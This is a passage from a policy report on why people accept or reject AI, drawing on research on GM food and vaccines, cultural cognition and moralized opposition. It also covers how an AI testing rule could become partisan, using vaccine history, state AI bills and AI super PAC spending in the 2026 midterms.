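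People might tick "risky" because they already disapprove. As a stricter check, Eriksson and colleagues therefore averaged the perceptions of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who did not, so that neither side's attitude could determine the result. The five qualities then explained 46.6 percent, which is still high for five tick-boxes and is the safer figure for a planner to use.

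In the same comparison, people who accepted a use and people who rejected it had similar views about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). This fits the German data, in which benefit also accounted for most of the gap.

The method is much better at predicting which uses will meet resistance than who will resist. Only 37 percent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses. But a ministry considering AI for court sentencing or benefit claims could cheaply ask a few hundred people to tick the five boxes before deciding. Reduced accountability counted clearly against uses by organisations but made almost no difference to personal ones. Making a named official answer for each decision might therefore make AI more acceptable in a benefits office, but it would do little for a companion app.

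### Values and group identity

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend a way of life. Someone who values equality readily notices the hazards of big industry, while someone who values free enterprise suspects that talk of such hazards is an excuse for regulation.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed this into a theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people fit their factual beliefs to the values of the groups they belong to. He and his colleagues place people on two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian.

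In a 2009 experiment, Kahan's team asked Americans about nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about. The cultural groups' opinions hardly differed among people who received no information, but differed more among those who read a balanced account of risks and benefits. In a later experiment, participants judged whether a fictional scientist with excellent credentials was a trustworthy expert on a subject such as climate change. They tended to say yes only when the scientist's conclusion suited their group. The team found similar patterns for the HPV vaccine.

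For the testing rule, the theory predicts that a neutral leaflet could widen the division it was meant to narrow, and that people will ask who wrote it. A government could check whether the division widens by sending the leaflet to a random half of a sample and comparing the gap between value groups in the two halves. The leaflet's average effect would not reveal a wider division, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

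Critics dispute how much the theory explains. In the 1990s the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that scales based on Douglas and Wildavsky's ideas accounted for only a small share of the differences in perceived risk. Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist, has argued that Kahan's scales partly measure political ideology, which would help explain why they predict political opinions. Another explanation for the results of the experiment with the fictional scientist is that people who already have good reasons for a belief may sensibly doubt an expert who denies it, without trying to defend a group.

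One well-known extension of the theory has not held up well. Kahan and colleagues reported that when people interpreted data about gun control, those who were good with numbers divided most sharply along party lines. But in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

Values seem to matter for genetically modified food. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a review, lists world views among the influences on how people see its risks, along with a preference for natural food and a dislike of foreign food cultures. The evidence that values matter for AI is weak so far, since Flanders and Nungsari found that people with different value profiles hardly differed in their views of it. Cultural cognition may be a better description of what opinion on AI could become than of current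 opinion.

### Trust in the people behind the technology

Research supports Woods's view that people judge a technology largely by the institutions behind it. Michael Siegrist, a Swiss risk researcher, proposed that people who trust the institutions involved in gene technology see more benefit and less risk in it, and are more accepting of it as a result. A meta-analysis cited in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) found that low trust in institutions was consistently associated with opposition to modified food. In the studies of AI that Brauner and colleagues review, people likewise trusted AI more in their personal lives than when companies and governments used it.

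If trust is the cause, acceptance should change when the operator changes and the technology stays the same. Researchers can test this by describing the same diagnostic system to every participant and randomly varying whether a public hospital, a start-up or a large technology company runs it. They should also ask why people distrust the operator or the regulator. People who think the regulator is incompetent may want better tests, while those who think it serves the industry will want someone else to do the testing.

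Distrust of people can also make AI more attractive. The media researchers Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar asked users about the moderation of online content and found that those who distrusted other humans tended to view machines more positively. Brauner and colleagues summarise another study in which people had mixed opinions about the fairness of automated decisions in general but, for some specific decisions, rated AI as highly as human experts or higher. This makes sense if people compare AI with whoever makes the decisions now. A tenant who believes that letting agents discriminate may welcome software that never sees her face, even if she thinks poorly of the company that sells it.

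Distrust of developers pushes people away from AI, but distrust of officials, doctors or judges can push them toward it. A survey that asks only about "trust in institutions" will mix up these two effects. The second effect is probably limited when a decision involves moral judgement. According to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents? (2026)*, many people see AI as a logical system that seeks the best outcome but doubt that it can understand the nuances of a moral case, and AI's opacity makes its decisions hard to explain to them.

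Trust seems to explain acceptance better than support for regulation, which it did not predict in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

### Opposition on moral grounds

All the explanations so far allow that opponents might change their minds if AI became safer, more useful or better run, but some opponents say they never would.

Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade against anything else. Many people think it wrong to buy and sell human organs, for instance, even if a market would save lives. In 2013, Scott et al. surveyed 859 Americans to look for the same attitude to genetic modification. They asked participants whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They classed opponents who agreed with the second statement as absolutists.

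After the researchers removed people who gave contradictory answers, 803 participants remained, of whom 64 percent opposed modified food. Absolutists made up 71 percent of the opponents and 46 percent of the whole sample. They also felt more disgust when they imagined somebody eating modified food, averaging 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters.

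This kind of refusal also occurs on issues unrelated to new technology. When Scott et al. asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72 percent of respondents were absolutely opposed. Anger, but not disgust, distinguished the absolutists from other opponents in that case.

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) repeated the main question with 1,599 people in three countries. Among opponents, 93.1 percent in France, 87.4 percent in Germany and 81.3 percent in the United States said that the consequences would not matter. In results the researchers presented at a 2019 conference, such absolutists made up about 85 percent of all respondents in France, 73 percent in Germany and 53 percent in the United States. Absolutists were also less willing than other opponents to eat modified food and more willing to campaign against it.

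*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applied the same approach to AI. In representative samples of Americans, opposition ranged from 6 to 44 percent, depending on the use. Most opponents said that benefits would not change their view, that the amount of use did not matter, and that the use would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. An early version of the study found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

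Moralized opposition to AI is real but smaller than the polls might suggest, because someone can call AI bad for society without wanting to prohibit any particular use. Absolutists make up at most 44 percent of the public for the least popular use and at most 6 percent for the most popular. In his introduction to a 2026 essay by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht describes the people who moralize AI as a loud minority.

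The study also found that people's moral attitudes to different uses of AI were correlated closely enough that a single underlying attitude could describe them. If people were weighing the risks and benefits of each use, we would expect more variation, because AI art and legal AI can go wrong in very different ways. When asked for their reasons, the moralizers usually gave practical ones. An official who answers a rejecter's complaint about errors might find that the rejecter then raises a different one.

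### What "nothing would change my mind" predicts

Several researchers doubt that absolutists mean what they appear to say. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five new studies of the question used to identify them. Most supposed absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. Absolutism fell to near zero once the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who still could not answer it. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to accept it there.

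The last result is understandable, because a person who has heard many assurances from an industry may not accept "suppose the risks are minor" as a premise, even for the sake of argument. She ticks "prohibit" based on the risks she thinks the technology actually has.

Another critique, *No Absolutism Here* (2016), reanalysed Scott et al.'s data and concluded that perceived harm predicted absolutists' judgements far better than disgust did. This objection is weaker, because absolutism in Scott et al.'s sense means refusing the trade-off, whether or not one sees harm. People who oppose organ markets, for example, also think that such markets hurt the poor, and they can believe this while refusing to allow the markets whatever the benefits. The role of disgust is also uncertain, since *What lies beneath?* (Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman, 2017) traced absolutism about modified food to a tendency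 to feel creeped out by strange things.

The most useful evidence for planners comes from *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops* (Inbar and Waldhof, 2022), partly because Inbar had helped produce the original finding. In a sample of 3,025 Germans, a large majority of opponents again said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their views. But their answers to further questions often did not fit an unconditional ban. Inbar and Waldhof conclude that the original answer expresses a strong moral belief rather than a literal policy demand.

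People are more flexible still when they shop. For *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) asked a representative group of French consumers what they would pay for similar products with and without genetically modified ingredients. Thirty-five percent refused the modified product, 42 percent would buy it if it was cheap enough, and the other 23 percent were indifferent or preferred it. For *How Would Swiss Consumers Decide if They Had Freedom of Choice?*, Aerni, Scholderer and Ermen (2011) sold clearly labelled organic, conventional and modified corn bread side by side in Switzerland, where voters had backed a ban on growing modified crops in 2005. Offering the modified bread increased total sales.

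The opposition may still have been serious. Noussair, quoted by the trade publication Just Food, explains that surveys capture people "in the role of a voter, not in the role of a consumer". A shopper can buy the cheaper loaf and still vote for a ban, so lawmakers who want to pass the testing rule need to know how people would vote.

There is direct evidence that people's moral attitudes toward AI predict how much they use it. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* followed up with earlier participants after 75 and 573 days, inviting them to do a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Participants whose moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less. That is a large difference after so long a gap, though it shows reluctance rather than total refusal. It also does not prove that moral attitudes caused the lower use, because a general dislike of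 AI could explain both.

Moral disapproval can extend to other people's use of AI. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies in which 1,219 people in three countries judged someone who had completed a task with AI to have worse moral character than someone who had done it unaided. Some enthusiasts may therefore keep quiet about using AI, which would make enthusiasts seem less common than they are.

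People who say that nothing would change their mind about a technology are more likely to avoid it and, at least for modified food, more willing to campaign against it. But this answer does not reliably identify people who would reject every compromise, so a survey should follow the question with specific cases. For instance, it could ask whether the respondent would still ban AI from hospitals if it were the only way to detect a certain cancer in time.

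### Whether such opposition is reasonable

In his chapter *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Gary Comstock separates intrinsic objections, which hold that modifying a plant is wrong in itself, from extrinsic ones, which concern possible harm. He finds no good basis for the intrinsic objections. He thinks the extrinsic ones have some merit, but not enough to justify giving up modified crops altogether.

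Comstock's verdict on crops does not necessarily apply to AI. *Beyond Killer Robots (2026)*, a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, one of which is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. A person can defend that view without predicting how often the machine would err. She might hold that somebody must be answerable for a killing, however rarely the machine errs.

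A flat refusal can also be prudent. Someone who agrees to reconsider a prohibition whenever a company produces a new study of the benefits will have to keep arguing with a party that has more money and more studies. Societies refuse to reopen the question of torture for partly similar reasons.

Refusing a technology can also harm people who had no part in the decision. Scott et al. mention golden rice, which scientists genetically modified to supply vitamin A to people in poor countries who lack it. Opponents of genetic modification have strongly resisted it. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello grants that a moral stand against AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

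How far someone who rejects AI must justify his position depends largely on what he is asking for. If he will not use a chatbot because he values doing his own writing, he does not need to defend that choice with a cost-benefit analysis. But if he wants the law to stop a hospital from using AI on other patients, those patients can fairly ask for reasons that they too could accept.

Officials may not notice moral reasons that differ from their own. *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals*, a Faunalytics summary of focus groups, reports that Western institutions tend to concentrate on harms to individuals and neglect concerns about loyalty, tradition and unnaturalness. A government that responds to "this is unnatural" with accident statistics has not answered the objection. Officials could at least ask what the person wants to protect.

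### What opponents know

One well-known study seems to support the idea that moralized opposition comes from ignorance. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food knew the least about science and genetics but believed they understood the subject best. They found the same pattern in the United States, France and Germany, and again for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

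The study does not show that lessons in genetics would change anyone's mind. People who feel sure they understand a subject have little reason to sign up for lessons, and someone who worries mainly about the power of seed companies could pass a genetics test without worrying any less. Opponents are also not generally worse at reasoning. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) gave 636 Germans three short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Opponents of modified food averaged 0.86 correct answers out of three, and supporters averaged 0.82.

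The pattern may not apply to AI either. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, and others in which people more familiar with AI tended to trust it more. To find out whether ignorance explains opposition to its testing rule, a government should use separate questions to measure what people know and how much they think they know. It should ask enthusiasts the same questions.

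### Explaining enthusiasts

Researchers have spent much more effort explaining why people reject technologies than why they welcome them, but the same theories apply to both. The affect heuristic predicts that people who love a chatbot will underrate its risks and people who hate it will overlook its uses. Distrust of human officials may lead some people to welcome AI, and cultural cognition predicts that people who admire free enterprise will readily believe that AI is safe.

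Experience is another likely cause. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, people who had used a particular kind of AI found it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. This may be partly because people try what they already like, though that probably explains less of the second correlation, since people often have no choice about AI at work or in a public office. Young Americans use chatbots heavily but have grown more negative about AI, so governments should not count on use making people enthusiastic.

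Some enthusiasts are absolutists too. Jauernig and colleagues gave supporters of modified food mirror-image versions of the statements they gave opponents, for example that it should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. Supporters agreed with an average of 1.4 of their three statements, and opponents with 2.3 of theirs. Absolutism rose with the strength of people's views among opponents but not among supporters, though the sample had only 14 strong supporters. Thirty-five percent of opponents and 24 percent of supporters said they would give a hypothetical five-euro donation to a group on their side.

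If AI follows the same pattern, rejecters will fight harder over the testing rule than enthusiasts will. A few enthusiasts might still oppose the rule no matter how dangerous the models became. They would be as hard to persuade with evidence as the most committed rejecter, and officials should not mistake them for neutral technical critics.

### Matching the response to the cause

The table below sets out the responses that each explanation implies for a government that has to defend its testing rule or decide on a use of AI. Most of these responses are inferences from the research, and few researchers have tried them on AI. A government should pilot a response with the people it is meant for before relying on it.

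| Cause | How to recognise it | Response that could address it | Response that would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | People describe the harm as catastrophic and beyond anyone's control | Tests before release, and a visible power to withdraw a model | Pointing out that cars kill more people |
| Unfamiliarity | Opposition falls among people randomly chosen to try the system | Supervised trials that people can leave | A glossy account of what AI will do in ten years |
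| Little visible benefit | People rate the risk as modest but see no use for the system | Benefits that reach the people who are objecting | Another round of safety tests |
| Lost accountability | People ask who will answer for a mistake | A named decision-maker and a right of appeal | A more accurate model |
| Group values | Balanced information drives value groups further apart | Messengers whom each group already respects | More facts from experts whom one side distrusts |
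| Distrust of developers or regulators | Acceptance changes when the operator changes | Independent testers who publish failures as well as passes | Advertising by the developer |
| Distrust of human decision-makers, which attracts people to AI | People prefer AI only where they think officials or professionals are unfair | Fixing the human service, and comparing its errors openly with the AI's | Warnings about the power of AI companies |
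| Moralized opposition | People still object when they fully accept that the system is safe and useful | Discussing the moral reason itself, limiting the uses that offend most, and leaving room to refuse | Evidence of even greater benefits |
| Moralized enthusiasm | People would allow a model whatever a test revealed | Showing that other people would bear the harm | Promising that the rule will cost developers little |

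## Judging whether the division will follow party lines

In the autumn of 2026, party accounted for only about 2 percent of Americans' disagreement over whether AI is good or bad for society, but a government planning the testing rule cannot count on that figure staying low. If supporters of one party come to see the tests as the other party's project, they may ignore a warning about a dangerous model, and the next government may abolish the tests.

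### How a technical question becomes partisan

Voters who cannot judge the technical evidence often follow politicians they trust. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other leader about which side their group takes, and it can reach people who know nothing else about the question.

Suppose engineers propose the testing rule before either party has discussed it. It could turn partisan in these steps:

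1. The sponsors choose a policy tool that touches an old dispute. A new federal agency with power to block products, for instance, revives the argument over how large government should be.
2. Interest groups join in. If the first groups to campaign for the rule already campaign for one party's causes, supporters of the other party notice.
3. A prominent politician takes a side, and rivals see an advantage in taking the other.
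4. Journalists report a contest between the parties, so people who have never read the rule learn where their group stands.
5. Lawmakers who privately like the rule begin to fear a challenge from within their own party. As they fall silent, the cue gets clearer.

Leaders may have reasons to divide public opinion. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a ruling group that is unsure which policy it will want next year. Such a group gains from keeping the public close to an even split, because a small push can then change the majority. When two rival groups alternate in power, each also has a reason to build a majority that the other cannot easily overturn. The model uses no data on real politicians, so it suggests a possible motive but doesn't show that anyone acts on it.

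### The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines

Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. American states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with almost no conflict, but the HPV vaccine caused a national dispute after 2006. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes much of the difference to how each vaccine reached the public.

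The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children. State health boards then added it to their vaccine lists through routine administrative decisions. Legislatures had long before delegated that power to the boards, so interest groups had little to fight over. Most parents heard about the vaccine from their own paediatrician.

Merck, the maker of the first HPV vaccine, instead asked for fast-track approval, which is reserved for treatments of serious diseases. Only cervical cancer qualified, so the approval was limited to women and girls, and newspapers were soon debating whether the vaccine would encourage promiscuity. Merck then paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. Its lobbying partner, Women in Government, was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.

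Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered that schoolgirls get the vaccine. Reporters uncovered the contributions, and the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Dozens of states considered similar laws, but only Virginia passed one, after Merck agreed to open a factory there.

*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that hepatitis B vaccine coverage among children stayed at 90 percent while legislatures argued about the HPV vaccine, but that only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV series by 2013.

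Kahan believes Merck hurried to dominate the market before a competitor's vaccine arrived. He thinks that without the fast track, regulators would have approved the vaccine for both sexes three years later, and insurance and public programmes would have paid for it without any mandate. Groups representing the religious right had promised not to oppose approval as long as the vaccine wasn't made compulsory. But some girls would have caught the virus during the longer wait.

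Comparing two vaccines cannot isolate a cause, because a vaccine for girls alone might have caused trouble even if a health board had considered it quietly. But an experiment by Kahan's team supports the account's claim about messengers. Participants read arguments about the HPV vaccine from fictional experts with different apparent values. The cultural groups moved further apart when participants saw an expert who seemed to share their values defend the view their group already favoured, and an expert with opposite values attack it. The difference between the groups disappeared when the experts swapped sides.

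Recruiting one ally from each side is not enough, though. Merck may have hoped that Perry's standing with religious conservatives would make up for its liberal lobbying partner. Once the payments became public, each side had somebody to distrust. Health experts had warned of the conflict, but no official at the CDC or the drug regulator was responsible for acting on such warnings. A government could assign that job before it announces the testing rule.

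### COVID-19 and the cost in deaths

The COVID-19 vaccines produced a much more damaging party gap, even though a Republican administration had helped to develop them. KFF Health News recounts how conservative media outlets questioned whether the vaccines were necessary and properly tested. Supporters booed Donald Trump when he said he had been vaccinated. Once mandates arrived, he strongly opposed them as a matter of personal liberty. Followers may therefore reject an elite cue, even from their own leader, if other trusted voices have already given them a different one, and the leader may then change sides to match them.

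Counties that voted for Trump in 2020 had substantially lower vaccination rates than those that voted for Biden, as *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States* notes. To see whether this difference showed up in deaths, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter records from 2017. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party would have died without the pandemic, and counted any deaths above that number as excess.

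During the first year of the pandemic, excess deaths hardly differed between Republicans and Democrats. From April 2021, when every adult could get a vaccine, deaths were 25.8 percent above the expected number among Republicans and 18.1 percent above it among Democrats, which made the Republican excess about 43 percent higher.

Wallace and colleagues had no individual vaccination records. The gap was larger in counties with low vaccination rates, which is consistent with vaccination differences causing it, but it appeared mainly in Ohio. Party affiliation may also be a proxy for poor health or a lack of insurance. Those disadvantages would probably have raised Republican deaths in the first year too, unless they mattered more with later variants.

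*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O’Brian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The study followed Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2 percent of those who called themselves very liberal died of internal causes such as cancer and heart disease, and the very conservative were 1.14 percentage points more likely to die of such causes. That gap was not limited to deaths from COVID-19, so vaccine refusal may not explain all the difference in Ohio. In separate opinion data, people on the right also trusted their own doctors less. The conflict over one vaccine may have spread to medicine generally, though these data cannot show which came first.

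More public spending may not close a partisan gap. According to *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, stronger health systems were associated with higher vaccine coverage among states that had voted for Biden, but not among those that had voted for Trump. The governor's party, by contrast, had no significant association with a state's death rate. Half the country could similarly ignore warnings from a well-funded AI testing body, even if the warnings were excellent.

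The partisan divide has spread only partly to other vaccines. In October 2026, the health research organisation KFF (2026) still found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among supporters of both parties. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that over seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, although attitudes are less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans.

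The quiet route that worked for hepatitis B may be harder to follow now, because it depended on expert bodies that politicians left alone. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration cut the number of vaccines recommended for routine use in children. Weeks later, KFF (2026) found that trust in the CDC was at its lowest since the pandemic and that fewer than half of adults were confident in federal agencies' ability to make such recommendations. Handing the testing rule to experts will keep it out of party conflict only while both parties have reason to leave the experts in place.

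### What divides lawmakers over AI

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked for the beginnings of polarization in AI policy by studying four legislative debates in three states between 2019 and 2022. They identified four possible triggers of party conflict.

| Trigger | Where the parties cooperated | Where they divided |
|---|---|---|
| How lawmakers define the problem | Idaho, 2019: nobody can see inside software that assesses defendants before trial | Colorado, 2021: insurers' software may discriminate by race |
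| Which policy tool they choose | Illinois, 2019: employers must tell applicants that AI will review their interview videos | Illinois, 2021: some employers must report applicants' race |
| Who takes part | Colorado, 2022: six academics support limits on facial recognition | Colorado, 2021: insurers and business groups oppose civil rights and consumer groups, with no academics present |
| Which existing policy area the issue joins | Colorado, 2022: schools and police together | Colorado, 2021: insurance, where the parties had long disagreed about regulation |

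Party divisions varied in size. Colorado's insurance bill passed on a party-line vote, while only a small group of Republicans opposed the 2021 bill in Illinois.

In Idaho, the bill's Republican sponsor redefined the problem midway. The original text required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents denied that racial bias existed, supporters argued instead that the public should be able to inspect the software. The legislature removed the bias requirement and passed the rest unanimously. Companies that insure bail payments had helped draft the bill, because software that led to more releases without bail threatened their business. Republicans could therefore support both regulation and an established industry.

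Jacobson and colleagues also invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in late 2021 and early 2022. Among the 129 who replied, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more over formal government regulation, which 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favoured. The gap also depended on how AI was used. For personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, 53 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but for police use the figures were 51 and 18 percent.

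Forty-five percent of the legislators would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of giving the government more capacity and expertise in AI. The parties may therefore accept the testing rule but disagree about who should carry out the tests.

The survey came before ChatGPT, and only about 2 percent of those invited replied. All four debates ended in laws, so the study could not observe bills that party conflict had blocked. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted the mild Illinois law as a first step, and Republicans as a way to avoid stricter ones. The researchers think that opportunities for agreement narrow as developers organise their lobbying and AI becomes attached to questions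 that already divide the parties.

### The party gap since 2025

In 2025, Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. But in September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats told YouGov that the risks were very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

These are different questions, so the increase is not a measured trend. But Republicans were slightly more alarmed in the 2024 latent class study, and the reversal of that gap in the autumn 2026 polls also suggests an increase.

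Here too, most of the disagreement is within the parties, despite the 24-point gap. Assuming three party groups of equal size, as in the earlier calculation, party accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in YouGov's answers, though that is more than twice the figure for the ABC question.

The partisan gap may partly reflect who holds office. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that the order clarified where the factions in American politics stand on AI. The order gave Republicans a reason to defend the technology and Democrats a reason to attack it. If the gap mainly reflects distrust of the president, it should shrink or reverse under a Democratic one. A gap that survived a change of president would worry planners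 more.

But Republican opinion has not simply followed the president. Nearly half of Republicans in the ABC poll still called AI bad for society, and Sanders and Schneier describe Trump voters and progressives protesting together against data centres.

Officials and journalists can widen the partisan gap by exaggerating it. In 2013, Kahan warned against grouping doubts about childhood vaccines with disbelief in evolution and climate change. Few people opposed the vaccines then, and he feared that the comparison would teach a large cultural group that opposing them was its position. Calling worry about AI a Democratic attitude could similarly teach worried Republicans that worrying is not their party's position.

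### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Technology companies and their investors spent heavily in the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The two largest networks of AI super PACs were Leading the Future, which received much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, and Public First, which supports regulation.

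Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal election filings. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature. He lost the primary in June, but told The Intercept that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

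The industry was more cautious afterwards. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says the committees changed tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties.

Most of the Republicans they backed in November lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $250 million figure in some news coverage also covers the cryptocurrency industry. The side the two industries backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their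 record is much better if every race is counted, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) points out that the extra victories came in races the candidates were always going to win.

None of this proves that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections regardless of who funds the advertising. The Bores race does show that the fight over AI regulation can happen within one party. Funding the industry's allies in both parties may even slow partisan sorting, because each party then keeps some members who oppose regulation. But secret funding can itself become a grievance, as Merck discovered. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

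### Why warnings of conflict and signs of calm can both be right

Borwein and colleagues expect politicians to find AI a promising subject. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes their study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, which surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on what AI would do to jobs, prices and product quality. The researchers found four types of belief, ranging from strong support to a sense of threat. People who felt threatened wanted policies that stop or delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs already lined up with political preferences, which makes the issue easy for politicians to use.

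In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They showed respondents competing political accounts of how AI and automation affect the economy, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. The accounts moved people's policy preferences in the intended directions, but also made people less likely to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions.

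Borwein and colleagues describe a pattern of beliefs that a politician could exploit, while Battiston and colleagues measure the immediate effect of trying to exploit such beliefs. A message can bring people's preferences closer to their party's without making them extreme or willing to act, in which case opinion would show partisan sorting with little issue polarization.

Time may also matter. Survey participants see a message only briefly, whereas leaders and media outlets repeated their messages for months during the conflict over COVID-19 vaccines. Battiston and colleagues think their result reflects people's uncertainty about AI's economic effects. If large job losses made those effects obvious, the same messages might lead people to protest. Neither study tested messages about severe AI accidents, so planners should be careful about applying the results to the testing rule.

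### Four strategies and the case against each

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues for keeping frontier safety out of public conflict for as long as possible. He thinks that once an AI question becomes highly salient, its outcome depends more on the economy and unrelated grievances than on the merits of a policy. Safety rules for frontier developers need to be precise, and he fears that heavy-handed ones would push companies to use powerful models internally, where the public has less influence. Compromise is also easier before politicians have committed to a position.

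Critics can object that this delays the public's say on a question that affects everyone. Leicht admits that the objection troubles him, but replies that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge their record. This answer is fair if lawmakers debate the rule in the open, but weaker if companies and officials settle it privately. Leicht's plan also needs someone to supply a credible threat of public anger, because he expects companies to compromise out of fear of something worse.

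Supporters of mobilization would rather use public anger at AI now. Most Americans already view AI negatively, and vocal opposition makes it riskier for politicians to do what the industry wants. Public pressure is particularly effective at stopping proposals. Leicht himself credits a loose alliance, from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction, with defeating attempts in Congress to block state AI laws.

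Anger is less useful for writing rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have begun arguing for AI safety, but Leicht considers their proposal ineffective and expects its success to depend on what voters think of democratic socialism. Many of AI's loudest critics also believe the technology is a scam, which gives them little reason to support tests for dangerous capabilities. If the results of Battiston and colleagues hold for safety, campaigners may change opinions without mobilizing anyone.

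A cross-party coalition avoids some of these problems. Jacobson and colleagues' cases suggest building one by talking about transparency, inviting academics, finding established industries that AI threatens, and avoiding policy areas in which the parties already have fixed positions. But its members may agree only on what to block. Leicht sees this happening in the alliance that defended state laws, now that it has to decide what it wants. Compromise can also remove the part of a bill that mattered most to some of its supporters, as it did in Idaho. For example, a testing rule could lose the government's power to stop a release and keep only a duty to publish results.

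Sanders and Schneier would leave the decision to ordinary politics. In a May 2025 survey they cite, more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. They see Trump's order as a favour to the industry against the wishes of both parties' voters. They want candidates of either party to campaign against the harms of AI, so that voters can hold somebody accountable. This is the most openly democratic of the strategies, but a candidate who wins on other issues can still claim a mandate on AI. A rule identified with one party may also be repealed after the next election. The vaccine cases suggest that the harm from partisan division can continue for years after the original argument.

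No study has compared these strategies directly. Better evidence on messengers and policy tools supports seeking sponsors from both parties for the testing rule early, before a prominent politician claims it. Lawmakers could leave the technical thresholds to an expert body and publish the tests and the reasons for them. Disputes about jobs and redistribution will probably become election issues anyway, so it makes sense to keep the testing rule out of any bill that covers them.

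### Warning signs to track

Any of these signs can appear by chance, so a planner should look for several moving together.

- The party gap on the testing rule itself grows in surveys that repeat the same wording. A gap in worry about AI matters less while supporters of both parties still want the tests.
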